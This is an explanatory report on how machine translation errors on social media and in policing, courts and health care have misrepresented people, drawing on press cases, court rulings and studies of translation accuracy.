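In October 2023 TikTok user ytkingkhan posted a video of his Instagram profile, which contained the word "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah", meaning "praise be to God". 404 Media reported that when he pressed "See translation", Instagram displayed "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". When he left only the Arabic phrase in the profile, Instagram correctly displayed "Thank God". After he published the video, Instagram translated the full profile as "Palestinian terrorists", followed by the flag and the praise to God.

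"Alhamdulillah" is a fixed religious phrase that people say in all sorts of everyday situations. The software translated it correctly each time but added a word, and in the first version a whole clause, that corresponded to nothing in the profile. The case is therefore not an example of a mistranslated idiom.

The result was an insult to Palestinians and a false statement about one person, displayed as if he had written it. The owner of a profile might never find out, because people seldom ask for a translation of their own words. ytkingkhan, who was not Palestinian, was deliberately testing a problem that a friend had pointed out, so the video is not an account of somebody's humiliation. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed the fault, apologised for a problem that had "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed it.

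Six days later, Meta had still not explained the cause, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*. Some people suspected a disgruntled employee or government interference. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia, researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought it more likely that the model had learned the association from text that calls Palestinians terrorists. Their explanation fits the tests, in which the Arabic phrase alone caused no problem and adding "Palestinian" produced the error. They could not confirm it because Meta would not say which model it used or what it had trained the model on. A list of banned words would not have helped much, because "terrorist" is an ordinary word in the news and a translator has to be able to use it.

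### A chief minister reported dead

After the actress B. Saroja Devi died in July 2025, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote in Kannada that he had paid his respects to her. Meta's software automatically translated the post into English, beginning "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." A second sentence read "Took darshan of Sarojadevi's earthly body and paid his last respects". Orie's *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death* reproduces the whole output.

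The software had attached the death to the wrong person. In Kannada, a description such as "who passed away yesterday" comes before the noun it describes, so here the description probably came right after the chief minister's name. The software also mistook the full stop after the actress's initial for the end of a sentence and split her name in two.

The one culturally specific expression, "darshan", did no damage. It means seeing a deity or a revered person, and here it refers to viewing the body before the funeral. The English translation kept the word, a strategy called borrowing, which is one of the five that Baker lists for idioms. Most Indian readers understand the word and others are puzzled by it, but nobody would conclude from it that the chief minister was dead.

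Siddaramaiah is a prominent politician, so the false news about him was easy to disprove, and he did so by complaining in public. He called the translation tool "dangerous", especially for official communication. On 16 July his media adviser, K. V. Prabhakar, wrote to Meta. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* reports that Karnataka wanted the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until its accuracy had reliably improved. Prabhakar also asked Meta to work with experts in the language and warned that many users might not realise they were reading a translation.

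Meta apologised the next day and announced a fix, but not a suspension. When Orie looked at the post again that Friday, the translation was still wrong. It no longer reported the chief minister's death, but it mistakenly made the dead actress the mourner, saying that she "paid his last respects".

In an earlier case, in January 2020, the office of Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's leader, posted in Burmese about a visit by the Chinese president, and Facebook's English version called Xi Jinping "Mr Shithole". Global Voices (2020) notes that Google Translate did not make the same error. Facebook took more than a day to correct the translation, apologised for the offence and temporarily switched off translation from Burmese into English. The error was a mistranslated proper name, and the Burmese post contained no figurative language.

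### How X made translation automatic

WeChat and Instagram users saw those errors only when they pressed a button to translate. In late March 2026, X began displaying translations automatically. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes the first launch as limited to the United States, while Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation* reports that it reached users in Japan at the same time. On 7 April, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that automatic display was going worldwide.

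Readers can turn off X's automatic translation for a particular language by tapping a gear icon on a translated post, according to TweakTown's *X's Grok AI now automatically translates posts and lets you edit photos*. The setting only changes what that reader sees, so authors can't use it to stop other people from seeing their posts in translation.

Unseen Japan argues that the old button did a useful job, because pressing it reminded people that a machine had translated what they were about to read. Now the English or Japanese simply appears, and readers may take every word for the author's own. The argument is plausible, and it matches the worry in Prabhakar's letter, but nobody seems to have tested how many readers on X notice. Comparing the two versions may also be harder than it was. Social Media Today mentions complaints from 2025 that Grok's translation replaced the original text when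 it used to appear below it. (The source for those complaints was a summary of users' posts written by Grok.)

### Wrong names and invented text on X

Some of Grok's errors predate automatic display. In January 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wrote a post in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, after the Maldivian president sent greetings for India's Republic Day. IANS (2026) gives the text, a conventional message of goodwill. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* reports that Grok's translation added a reference to hostile campaigns. Relations between the two countries had been tense, so readers could easily have believed the mistranslation.

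Complaints grew after the spring. On 1 July the Japanese-Brazilian novelist Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Portuguese, wrote that X's translation displayed things that authors had never written. About 84,000 people liked the post. Unseen Japan, which reported on the post, also describes a case in which the software replaced the title of a Japanese visual novel with that of an unrelated franchise.

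Two weeks later, Holwerda (2026), in *Twitter's "AI" translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography*, shared screenshots of harmless posts that Grok's translations had made obscene. In November, Japan's trade minister, Ryosei Akazawa, complained that the feature had put wrong names into his posts three times (bdnews24.com, *Japan minister blames X translation tool for naming Hasina instead of Tarique*, 2026).

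| Post | What it was about | What X displayed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modi, January | Goodwill between India and the Maldives | A reference to "anti-India campaigns" | Invented text |
| Game account, by July | The visual novel *Mahōtsukai no Yoru* | *Mahō Shōjo Madoka Magica* | Wrong name |
| Unnamed user, July | A man making coffee | The man masturbating on a commercial flight | Invented text |
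| Unnamed user, July | A video game | A pornographic video involving a stepmother | Invented text |
| Akazawa, 28 October | A meeting with Tarique Rahman, prime minister of Bangladesh | A meeting with Sheikh Hasina, the ousted prime minister | Wrong name |
| Akazawa, November | An online meeting with Kuwait's oil minister | A meeting with Qatar's energy minister | Wrong name |

Akazawa's third complaint concerned a post about the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which also carried a wrong name in translation.

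His case is the best record of an author's embarrassment, because he described it himself. He feared that Bangladeshis would think Japan's economy minister did not know who their prime minister was. He also wrote that the error had caused widespread confusion abroad, but he is the only source for that claim. Hasina governed Bangladesh for fifteen years before an uprising removed her in 2024, so "prime minister of Bangladesh" probably appears beside her name far more often than beside Rahman's in a model's training data. That would explain the substitution, but X has not confirmed it. The Japanese post named Rahman correctly, so comparing the names in the two versions could have caught the mistake.

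The screenshots of obscene translations came from the writer Parker Molloy, the technology site Futurism reported them, and Holwerda commented on that report. These examples are harder to judge because he gives the English output but not the original words. The software could have mistranslated a slang term with a sexual second meaning, or made up the whole sentence. Holwerda, a former translator with a low opinion of AI translation, blames pornography in Grok's training data, but this is a guess. He also warns that a woman whose innocent message turned pornographic could face violence from her family in some places, which is plausible, though he cites no case of it.

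### The quarrel between French and Japanese users

In October 2026, French and Japanese users of X spent days insulting one another. In *Why French and Japanese X Users Declared War On Each Other*, Allen (2026) links the quarrel to large protests in France over living costs and education funding. Some Japanese users shared images of the unrest as a warning about immigration. One account with nearly 200,000 followers posted an AI-generated picture of an elderly couple robbed and stripped by a masked gang, and told readers that Japan would soon look the same. The post received more than 29,000 likes.

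The Chinese newspaper Global Times (环球时报) gives a different starting point for the dispute in *某些日本人呢？出来走两步啊！"法国网民较上劲了…* (2026). It reports that protesters in Paris had used characters from *One Piece*, a Japanese comic about resisting corruption and oppression. Japanese users who had mostly seen footage of looting accused them of using the comic to promote violence, and some of the accusations were racist. The two accounts are compatible, since images and comic characters were circulating at the same time.

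The insults soon moved beyond the protests. A French post saying that without manga and food the Japanese were "just Nazis" got more than 106,000 likes. Japanese users replied by bringing up France's defeat by Germany in 1940, and two of those replies got 66,000 and 41,000 likes. A French-speaking user's joke about "Little Boy", the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima, got 324,000 likes.

All of these posts would cause offence even if translated correctly. "Just Nazis" is as insulting in French as in Japanese, and the bomb's name is the same in both languages. Allen writes of misunderstandings that escalated, but the posts he quotes are hostile in the original. 环球时报 likewise describes automatic translation as helping the two sides to fight and does not blame its errors. On this evidence, the quarrel came from hostile posts that X translated well enough for the other side to understand.

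Mistranslation may still have made some of it worse. Nobody has published a comparison of the original posts with the translations readers saw, and translation can easily make a sarcastic remark seem sincere. It is also unclear how much the automatic display of translations contributed, because the like counts don't separate French speakers who enjoyed a French joke from Japanese speakers who read it in translation. Allen mentions Taiwanese media reports of a surge in disputes involving Japanese users in April, soon after the feature arrived. The timing is consistent with a link, but X's ranking of posts determines who sees them, and anger tends to attract attention in any language.

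The argument resumed in November, after the White House published a campaign image in the style of *One Piece*. A French user asked sarcastically where the Japanese critics had gone, and the post drew 2.2 million views in less than a day. Several Japanese users replied that they had objected to the American use of anime many times, but that the French hadn't heard them. Automatic display evidently does not show everyone the same posts.

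### Embarrassment and friendship through correct translations

A good translation can also embarrass an author. In *推特是全世界人民的弱智吧*, an essay from a Chinese news site, 黄瓜汽水 (2026) describes an unknown user, writing for a few followers, who lamented in Spanish that his penis was small. X translated the post and pushed it to an enormous audience, and he asked why so many people were coming to read it. A more accurate translation would not have helped him, because he had expected only a small audience to read the post.

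Kanon Aoki, a former Japanese television presenter, similarly complained in April that posts by a tiny minority were giving foreigners a bad opinion of Japanese people, as Al Bawaba's *X accused of ruining Japan's reputation by former TV presenter* (2026) reports. People's Daily Online's *X's auto-translation feature exposes Japan's wartime denialism to the world* (2026) welcomes the same exposure because it lets the world read posts that deny Japanese atrocities in the Second World War. The Chinese Communist Party owns the outlet and has good reason to enjoy Japan's discomfort. But Aoki and the outlet agree that the translations convey what the posts mean, and that people are offended by that meaning.

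The same feature has also made people like one another. 黄瓜汽水 considers Grok excellent at translating swearing, and finds it less stiff than Google Translate and less obviously artificial than ChatGPT. The essay describes a Russian reader who marvelled at how natural the swearing sounded in a Korean's complaint about an employer. In another exchange, a Japanese user asked why China does so well in individual sports and so badly in team ones. A Chinese user answered with a saying about people who are a sky full of stars when scattered and a heap of shit when gathered. The translation kept both the image and the joke, and Japanese readers admired the saying as worthy of the land of Li Bai, the Tang dynasty poet.

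Other friendly exchanges did not involve slang. QOSHE's *Shades of hope and danger in X's automatic AI translation quirk* (2026), a copy of a Japanese newspaper column, opens with an American telling "my Japanese friends" about the Southern habit of putting peanuts in cola. A manga artist's story about meeting American servicemen in a barbecue restaurant had about 24 million views, and former US service members replied with their own memories. In *Did Elon Musk Unite or Divide The World With Translated Twitter Posts* (2026), the Nigerian writer Adeyinka credits X with translating more accurately than before and bringing cultures together, but also lists harms.

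This praise is anecdotal, as are the complaints, and readers who say a translation sounds natural usually can't check it against the original. Still, the praise makes it hard to argue that Grok generally ruins slang.

### What nobody has counted

The largest recent study of opinions about machine translation is of little use for studying embarrassment. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from Facebook, Reddit, Bluesky and Mastodon between 2019 and 2025. An LLM sorted them by the writer's apparent role, and 79,286 fitted one of four communities: AI developers, language learners, professional translators and language service providers (businesses that sell translation and similar services). A second program labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative.

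The table covers posts about particular systems. Each figure is the percentage of positive posts minus the percentage of negative ones.

| Community | About NMT systems | About LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | +21.1 | +7.8 |
| Language learners | +3.9 | +29.7 |
| Language service providers | +15.8 | +14.1 |
| Professional translators | −20.8 | −25.6 |

Translators were the only group with more complaints than praise, and they liked LLMs even less than the older systems. Wang and colleagues suspect that translators' fear for their jobs is part of the reason. The figures for translators are based on only 414 and 211 posts. In discussing quality, developers tended to focus on a model's performance, while the other groups cared more about context, terminology and formality. Translators also criticised style and tone, which developers generally viewed favourably. This fits the evidence that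 models convey content better than politeness.

People who checked a sample agreed with 82% of the community labels overall but only 73% on Facebook, which supplied about three-quarters of the material. The filter also missed some advertisements on Facebook, which may have made the service providers look more enthusiastic than they are.

More importantly for embarrassment and offence, none of the four communities consists of ordinary people who chat or read posts through translation. X is missing because it stopped giving free access to its data in 2023. The study measured attitudes to the technology, so it can't show how often a translation had embarrassed or insulted anyone. There appears to be no published survey of how often this happens in a representative sample of users. The nearest evidence is from small experiments such as Robertson and Díaz's chats, in which some participants found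 their partners abrupt or demanding.

Press cases can't show how often machine translation causes serious offence, because they don't include the total number of translations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform displays 100 million translated posts a day and one in a million contains a serious insult. That makes 100 insults a day, enough to supply journalists with stories for years, although a typical user might never see one. If the rate were a thousand times higher, press coverage could look much the same, because newspapers have room for only a few stories and prefer those about prime ministers and obscenities. In either case, they would not report a message that merely sounded cold to a friend. Tencent, Meta and X could estimate the rate by having bilingual people check a random sample of their translations, but none of them appears to have published such a figure.

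## Mistranslation in policing, courts and health care

People have fewer ways to correct a mistranslation when the police or a hospital act on it. Siddaramaiah could announce publicly that he was alive, and Ann James could ask a friend what her colleague had meant, but a man whose post the police read in translation may never see that translation, and may learn of the error only when officers arrive. Officials also use translation software to question or instruct people who can't read the original. A driver who says yes to a garbled question may give up a legal right, and a patient who follows a garbled instruction may come to harm.

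Very little of the evidence on mistranslation in policing, courts and health care concerns idioms, but it is often better than the evidence on social media, because judges hear witnesses and hospitals ask professional translators to check the machine translations.

### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, smiling beside a bulldozer with a coffee and a cigarette. He was at work in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. His Arabic caption was a morning greeting. Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him.

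*Mistranslated 'good morning' FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) reports that the police confirmed detaining a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement through his Facebook page and releasing him when the suspicion proved false. They would neither confirm nor deny the rest of the story, which came from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, including the wording of the two translations and the claim that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police said they released him "immediately", but Haaretz said it took a few hours.

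A Facebook engineering manager told Gizmodo that the company's systems "made an error last week that misinterpreted what this individual posted", and apologised to the man and his family (Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'*). The arrest and the mistranslation are both well supported. The claim that officers relied on the translation alone rests on Haaretz's reporting, though the man's quick release is consistent with it.

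Context usually helps a reader spot a mistranslation, but here the photograph seemed to confirm it, because attackers had used bulldozers before. Magid (2017) reports in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* that the police combined the picture with the false translation and assumed that the man was planning an attack.

Haaretz's explanation of the error was so confusing that the linguistics blog Language Log devoted a post to it, *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). In the comments, readers who knew Arabic discussed the word in the caption, "يصبحهم", which literally means "may he make them spend the morning". One reader took it as short for a common blessing, "may God make them spend the morning well".

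The readers disagreed about how this became "hurt them". Changing one letter gives "يذبحهم" ("he slaughters them"), but that is stronger than "hurt". Leaving out one letter gives "يصبهم", which can mean to hurt or afflict. Some dictionaries also list a rare sense of the original verb, to attack in the morning. Facebook did not say which explanation was right, if any.

The greeting is arguably an idiom, because it is a fixed phrase that omits its most important word. Facebook's system did not translate it literally, which would have produced the odd but harmless "May he make them spend the morning". It either misidentified the word or used an absurd sense of it, much as Microsoft's system translated a Hebrew endearment as "like a cow". The dialect probably contributed, since one reader found that Google Translate turned the same word into "Become them". Anyone who spoke the local Arabic could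 have recognized the greeting and cleared the man immediately.

### "Can I search the car?"

American police generally need a warrant to search a car unless an exception applies, such as the driver's consent. In federal cases the prosecution has to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas decided *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018) on that standard. Trooper Ryan Wolting had stopped Cruz-Zamora on a Kansas highway at about three in the morning on 21 September 2017.

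Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop in the patrol car, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen. Wolting later testified that he had typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and had pointed to his eyes and then to the car. Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah, go". Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

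Google Translate translated "Can I search the car" into Spanish as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches* explains that "search" can mean to look through something or to look for it. "Buscar" means to look for, so Wolting was asking to look for a car that was in front of them. Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car".

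The error came from an ambiguous word rather than an idiom. "Search" has two ordinary meanings, and the translation used the one that the situation ruled out. Two professional interpreters testified about the translation, and one called the sentence a literally correct version of the wrong question. They also told the court that Google Translate cannot take context into account. That overstates the limitation, because an NMT system does use the rest of the sentence, but the software had no information about the traffic stop.

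Cruz-Zamora could have guessed what Wolting wanted, since nobody needs permission to look for a car in plain view, but Judge Carlos Murguia ruled that a guess did not establish consent. The "yes" might have answered a different question or acknowledged what sounded like an order. By one interpreter's count, Cruz-Zamora had told Wolting nine times during the stop that he did not understand. Moments before he said yes, he had answered "No" when Wolting asked whether he understood.

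The court also had no exact record of what Cruz-Zamora had read and agreed to. The car's camera captured his spoken answers, but nobody saved the typed questions or the Spanish on the screen, so "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" is a reconstruction.

The prosecution argued that the drugs should still count as evidence because Wolting had trusted the software in good faith. Murguia disagreed. He wrote that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a warrantless search, especially when more reliable options exist.

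Other courts have accepted "buscar". In a 2017 Texas case, *Salas Antuna*, an officer asked "Puedo buscar" while pointing to his eyes and to the vehicle, and the judge allowed the evidence. The officer had first asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the boot, which was independent evidence that he understood.

A better translation does not guarantee a better result for the prosecution. In the case of a driver named Ramirez-Mendoza, Google Translate apparently used "registrar", the normal Spanish verb for a police search. But Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* quotes the court as unconvinced, because the prosecution had offered no evidence that "registrar" means "to search". The prosecution needed proof that the driver had understood. In *Zhang*, a 2005 case that Murguia discusses, that proof came from a recorded phone call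 in which a Mandarin-speaking driver said the police had wanted to look into the back of her car and that she had given permission.

### Asking to "see" the luggage

In a similar case from Pennsylvania, the software may have translated the crucial word correctly. Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on 12 December 2018, and the two men passed a phone back and forth, speaking into Google Translate. Hoy asked whether he could "see" the luggage. Carmenates said yes, walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a different bag and gestured for him to open it. It contained marijuana, and Hoy found more in the other bags, about 39 pounds in all.

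A police officer who asks "Can I see your luggage?" is probably making an indirect request to look inside it, but the literal request is only to see the luggage. Carmenates testified that he took the question literally. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Vismani Canales Carmenates*, Judge Dubow (2021) wrote for the majority of the state's Superior Court that Hoy should have used a more precise term, such as "search" or "look inside". The ambiguity was in Hoy's English, so even a perfect translation would have preserved it.

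Hoy also had a consent form in his car that was already in Spanish, and he did not use it. He knew that the software made mistakes. Some of Carmenates's long answers had produced no translation at all, and one came out partly as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". (There was a large toy bear in the car.)

There were other problems besides language. Hoy still had the driver's documents, never told him he could refuse, and kept him standing in the cold without a jacket. The case was also close, and the judges disagreed. A smaller panel of the same court found the consent valid in 2020, but the court then agreed to hear the appeal again and ruled for Carmenates.

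### Arabic posts about depression and suicide

The police in the "good morning" case saw a threat that did not exist, but a translation can also hide a real danger from someone who might have helped. In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) studied this risk using a collection of 20,000 Arabic Twitter posts that people had already labelled as showing depression, depression with suicidal thoughts, or neither.

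The researchers translated the posts into English with Google Translate and ran a classifier on the translations to detect signs of mental illness. They then examined posts that showed depression in Arabic but that the classifier did not flag in English. About 2,200 were mistranslated, and about 800 of those contained critical errors, meaning fluent English that dangerously changed the message. A bilingual annotator sorted the critical errors by cause.

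| Cause | Share of critical errors | What the writer meant | Google Translate's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | About a third | I want to die now | My father is now dead |
| Grammar | 25% | I really want to commit suicide | I really don't want to commit suicide |
| Spelling, missing vowels or punctuation | About 20% | I have no appetite even for food | Even the food is not the same as eating |
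| Vocabulary | 17% | I have anxiety | I feel tight |
| Omission | 7% | I wish to kill myself | I kill myself |

Most of these errors do not involve idioms. In Gulf Arabic, for instance, the word for "I want" can look the same as "my father". The list has no category for figurative language, so the frequency of such errors is unknown, but two examples are close to figurative. "I feel tight" is a literal translation of a conventional Arabic expression for anxiety. Another phrase means "I want to die and be released", in the sense of escaping from the world, but Google Translate repeatedly rendered it as "I want to die and kill you". A dialect word again caused the error, which made a person in despair look like a danger to others.

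The study does not give an error rate for Arabic posts, because the researchers looked only at posts the classifier had missed. They also did not trace any case in which someone went without help. They used a version of Google Translate from 2024 or earlier, and a current LLM may well handle dialect better.

They also used automatic metrics to score the translations containing the critical errors, about 800 in all, against corrected versions. On average, the faulty translations scored 0.30 out of 1 on BLEU, 0.56 on METEOR and 0.91 on BERTScore. Saadany and colleagues conclude that such scores create false confidence. The 0.91 is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because BERTScore tends to be high for almost any translation, and a rescaled version designed to correct for this gave 0.51. The researchers also had no set of good translations to show what a normal score would be.

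Their breakdown by type of error is more convincing. Except for BERTScore, the metrics tended to give their highest scores when the software had dropped a word or mistranslated a negation or a preposition. The mistranslation "I really don't want to commit suicide" shares nearly every word with the correct translation, so a metric that counts overlapping words barely penalises it. The test did not include newer neural metrics such as COMET, some of which are biased towards literal translations.

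### Hospital discharge instructions

Most medical research on machine translation concerns discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from hospital. Studies from before 2025 mainly tested Google Translate and are now out of date. In one, 8% of its Spanish translations were wrong and 2% could have caused significant harm. For Chinese, the figures were 19% and 8%. Another study found accuracy of 94% for Spanish but only 55% for Armenian.

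*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful recent comparison, though it still used an NMT system. The researchers divided 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Microsoft's translator and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages, and other professionals scored the translations without knowing which were which. The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one error that could harm a patient or impair or delay care.

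| Language | Sections, software | Sections, professionals | Whole instructions, software | Whole instructions, professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 | 82 | 38 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 | 97 | 32 |

The professionals made mistakes too, but in three of the languages the software made far more. The Spanish difference for whole instructions could be due to chance. The published examples are mostly wrong words and omissions. A feeding tube became a "test tube", and a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery became one about "changes in poetry". In another case, the software left out the instruction to take rescue medicine. None of these errors involved an idiom. The surrounding text made clear which medical terms "tube" and "sensation" needed.

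Results for LLMs are more encouraging but come from narrower tests. The review *Beyond translation* reports a 2025 study in which both ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences into Spanish and Chinese without an error that could affect care. For Russian, the figure was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate.

The Chinese figure seems to contradict the Seattle results, but part of the gap comes from counting sentences in one study and longer passages in the other. Suppose that one sentence in ten contains a serious error and that errors occur independently. The chance of at least one in a passage of $n$ sentences is

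$$1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 41% for five sentences and 88% for twenty. A system that translates nine sentences out of ten safely can still put an error in most patients' instructions. The studies also used different systems and texts, so the calculation can't explain the whole difference.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, as available in September 2024. Professional translators scored four sets of instructions in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The translators flagged potentially harmful errors from Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4.

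ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors, but with only twelve translations from each system, this is weak evidence that it is safe. The harmful errors that did occur involved abbreviations and the explanation of a diagnosis. The item on the scoring form closest to idioms covered ordinary words used in an unconventional way, and the translators reported no dangerous errors of that kind.

*Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these LLM tests, examined Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions. Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. Spanish was also the language in which the Seattle hospital's older type of system matched the professionals, so the result is little evidence of how accurate Claude would be in Somali.

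Written instructions are also a poor test of idioms. In Seattle, 27 of the 34 sets came entirely from templates. Patients describing pain or distress in their own words are more likely to use slang and figurative language, as the Arabic posts show, but these studies did not test what patients say.

### How clinicians check that a patient has understood

*Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) reports interviews with 20 American clinicians about how they deal with language barriers. Nineteen used Google Translate to check words in a language they partly knew. Clinicians usually used it for whole conversations only as a last resort. One doctor on a morning round turned to it after waiting 15 minutes for an interpreter. Clinicians were willing to use it for questions such as "Are you hurting?" but wanted an interpreter when a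 patient had to consent to surgery. Murguia had made nearly the same distinction for the police.

The clinicians knew that a patient's "yes" can be misleading. Some patients told the doctor they understood and later admitted their doubts to a nurse. Several clinicians therefore used teach-back, in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. The phone call in *Zhang* was similarly convincing because the driver described the request herself. Teach-back could also reveal a misunderstood idiom, since it tests what the patient understood from the translation. But if the answer has to go through the same software, the software can introduce a new error. One doctor who had no interpreter for Marshallese avoided this by miming and drawing instructions, then having patients mime or draw them back.

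Clinicians also replaced jargon with plain words, watched whether patients reacted to bad news as expected, and asked interpreters to repeat in English what they had told patients. The interviews do not show how many errors each method catches.

In one experiment, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two software aids with physicians, who had to decide whether translated emergency instructions were fit to show to a patient (*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*). Automatic quality scores made the physicians better at judging when to rely on a translation. Back-translation helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, which the scores often missed.

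Back-translation suits discharge instructions, where its weakness with idioms matters less because they probably contain few. A physician who reads "test tube" or "changes in poetry" in English will notice the error at once, and Wolting could have caught the mistake in the same way by reading "Can I find the car".

### Rules on human review

The US regulation *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, current to 20 July 2026), issued under the Affordable Care Act, requires health care providers to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". The rule therefore covers idioms as well as medical terms. When a patient needs spoken interpretation, the provider must offer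 a qualified interpreter.

The regulation sets no deadline for the review. In a letter, the federal health department asks for critical documents to be reviewed "as soon as practicable", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. That wording seems to allow a hospital to give a patient the translation first and check it later, when the patient may already have acted on it.

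Waiting for a professional translation also has risks. Martos and colleagues note that a written translation commonly takes several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in that language. For many patients, the realistic alternative to an unchecked machine translation is instructions in English.

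The health-care rule does not apply to traffic stops. Wolting testified that his department had no policy against using Google Translate, and in both search cases judges assessed the translation only after the search. The Justice Department has issued new guidance on language access. NILC's *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), a commentary from an immigrants' rights group, argues that existing civil rights law still applies. Police can have a professional translate routine requests, such as consent to a search, in advance, as the Pennsylvania State Police had done with the form that Hoy left in his car.
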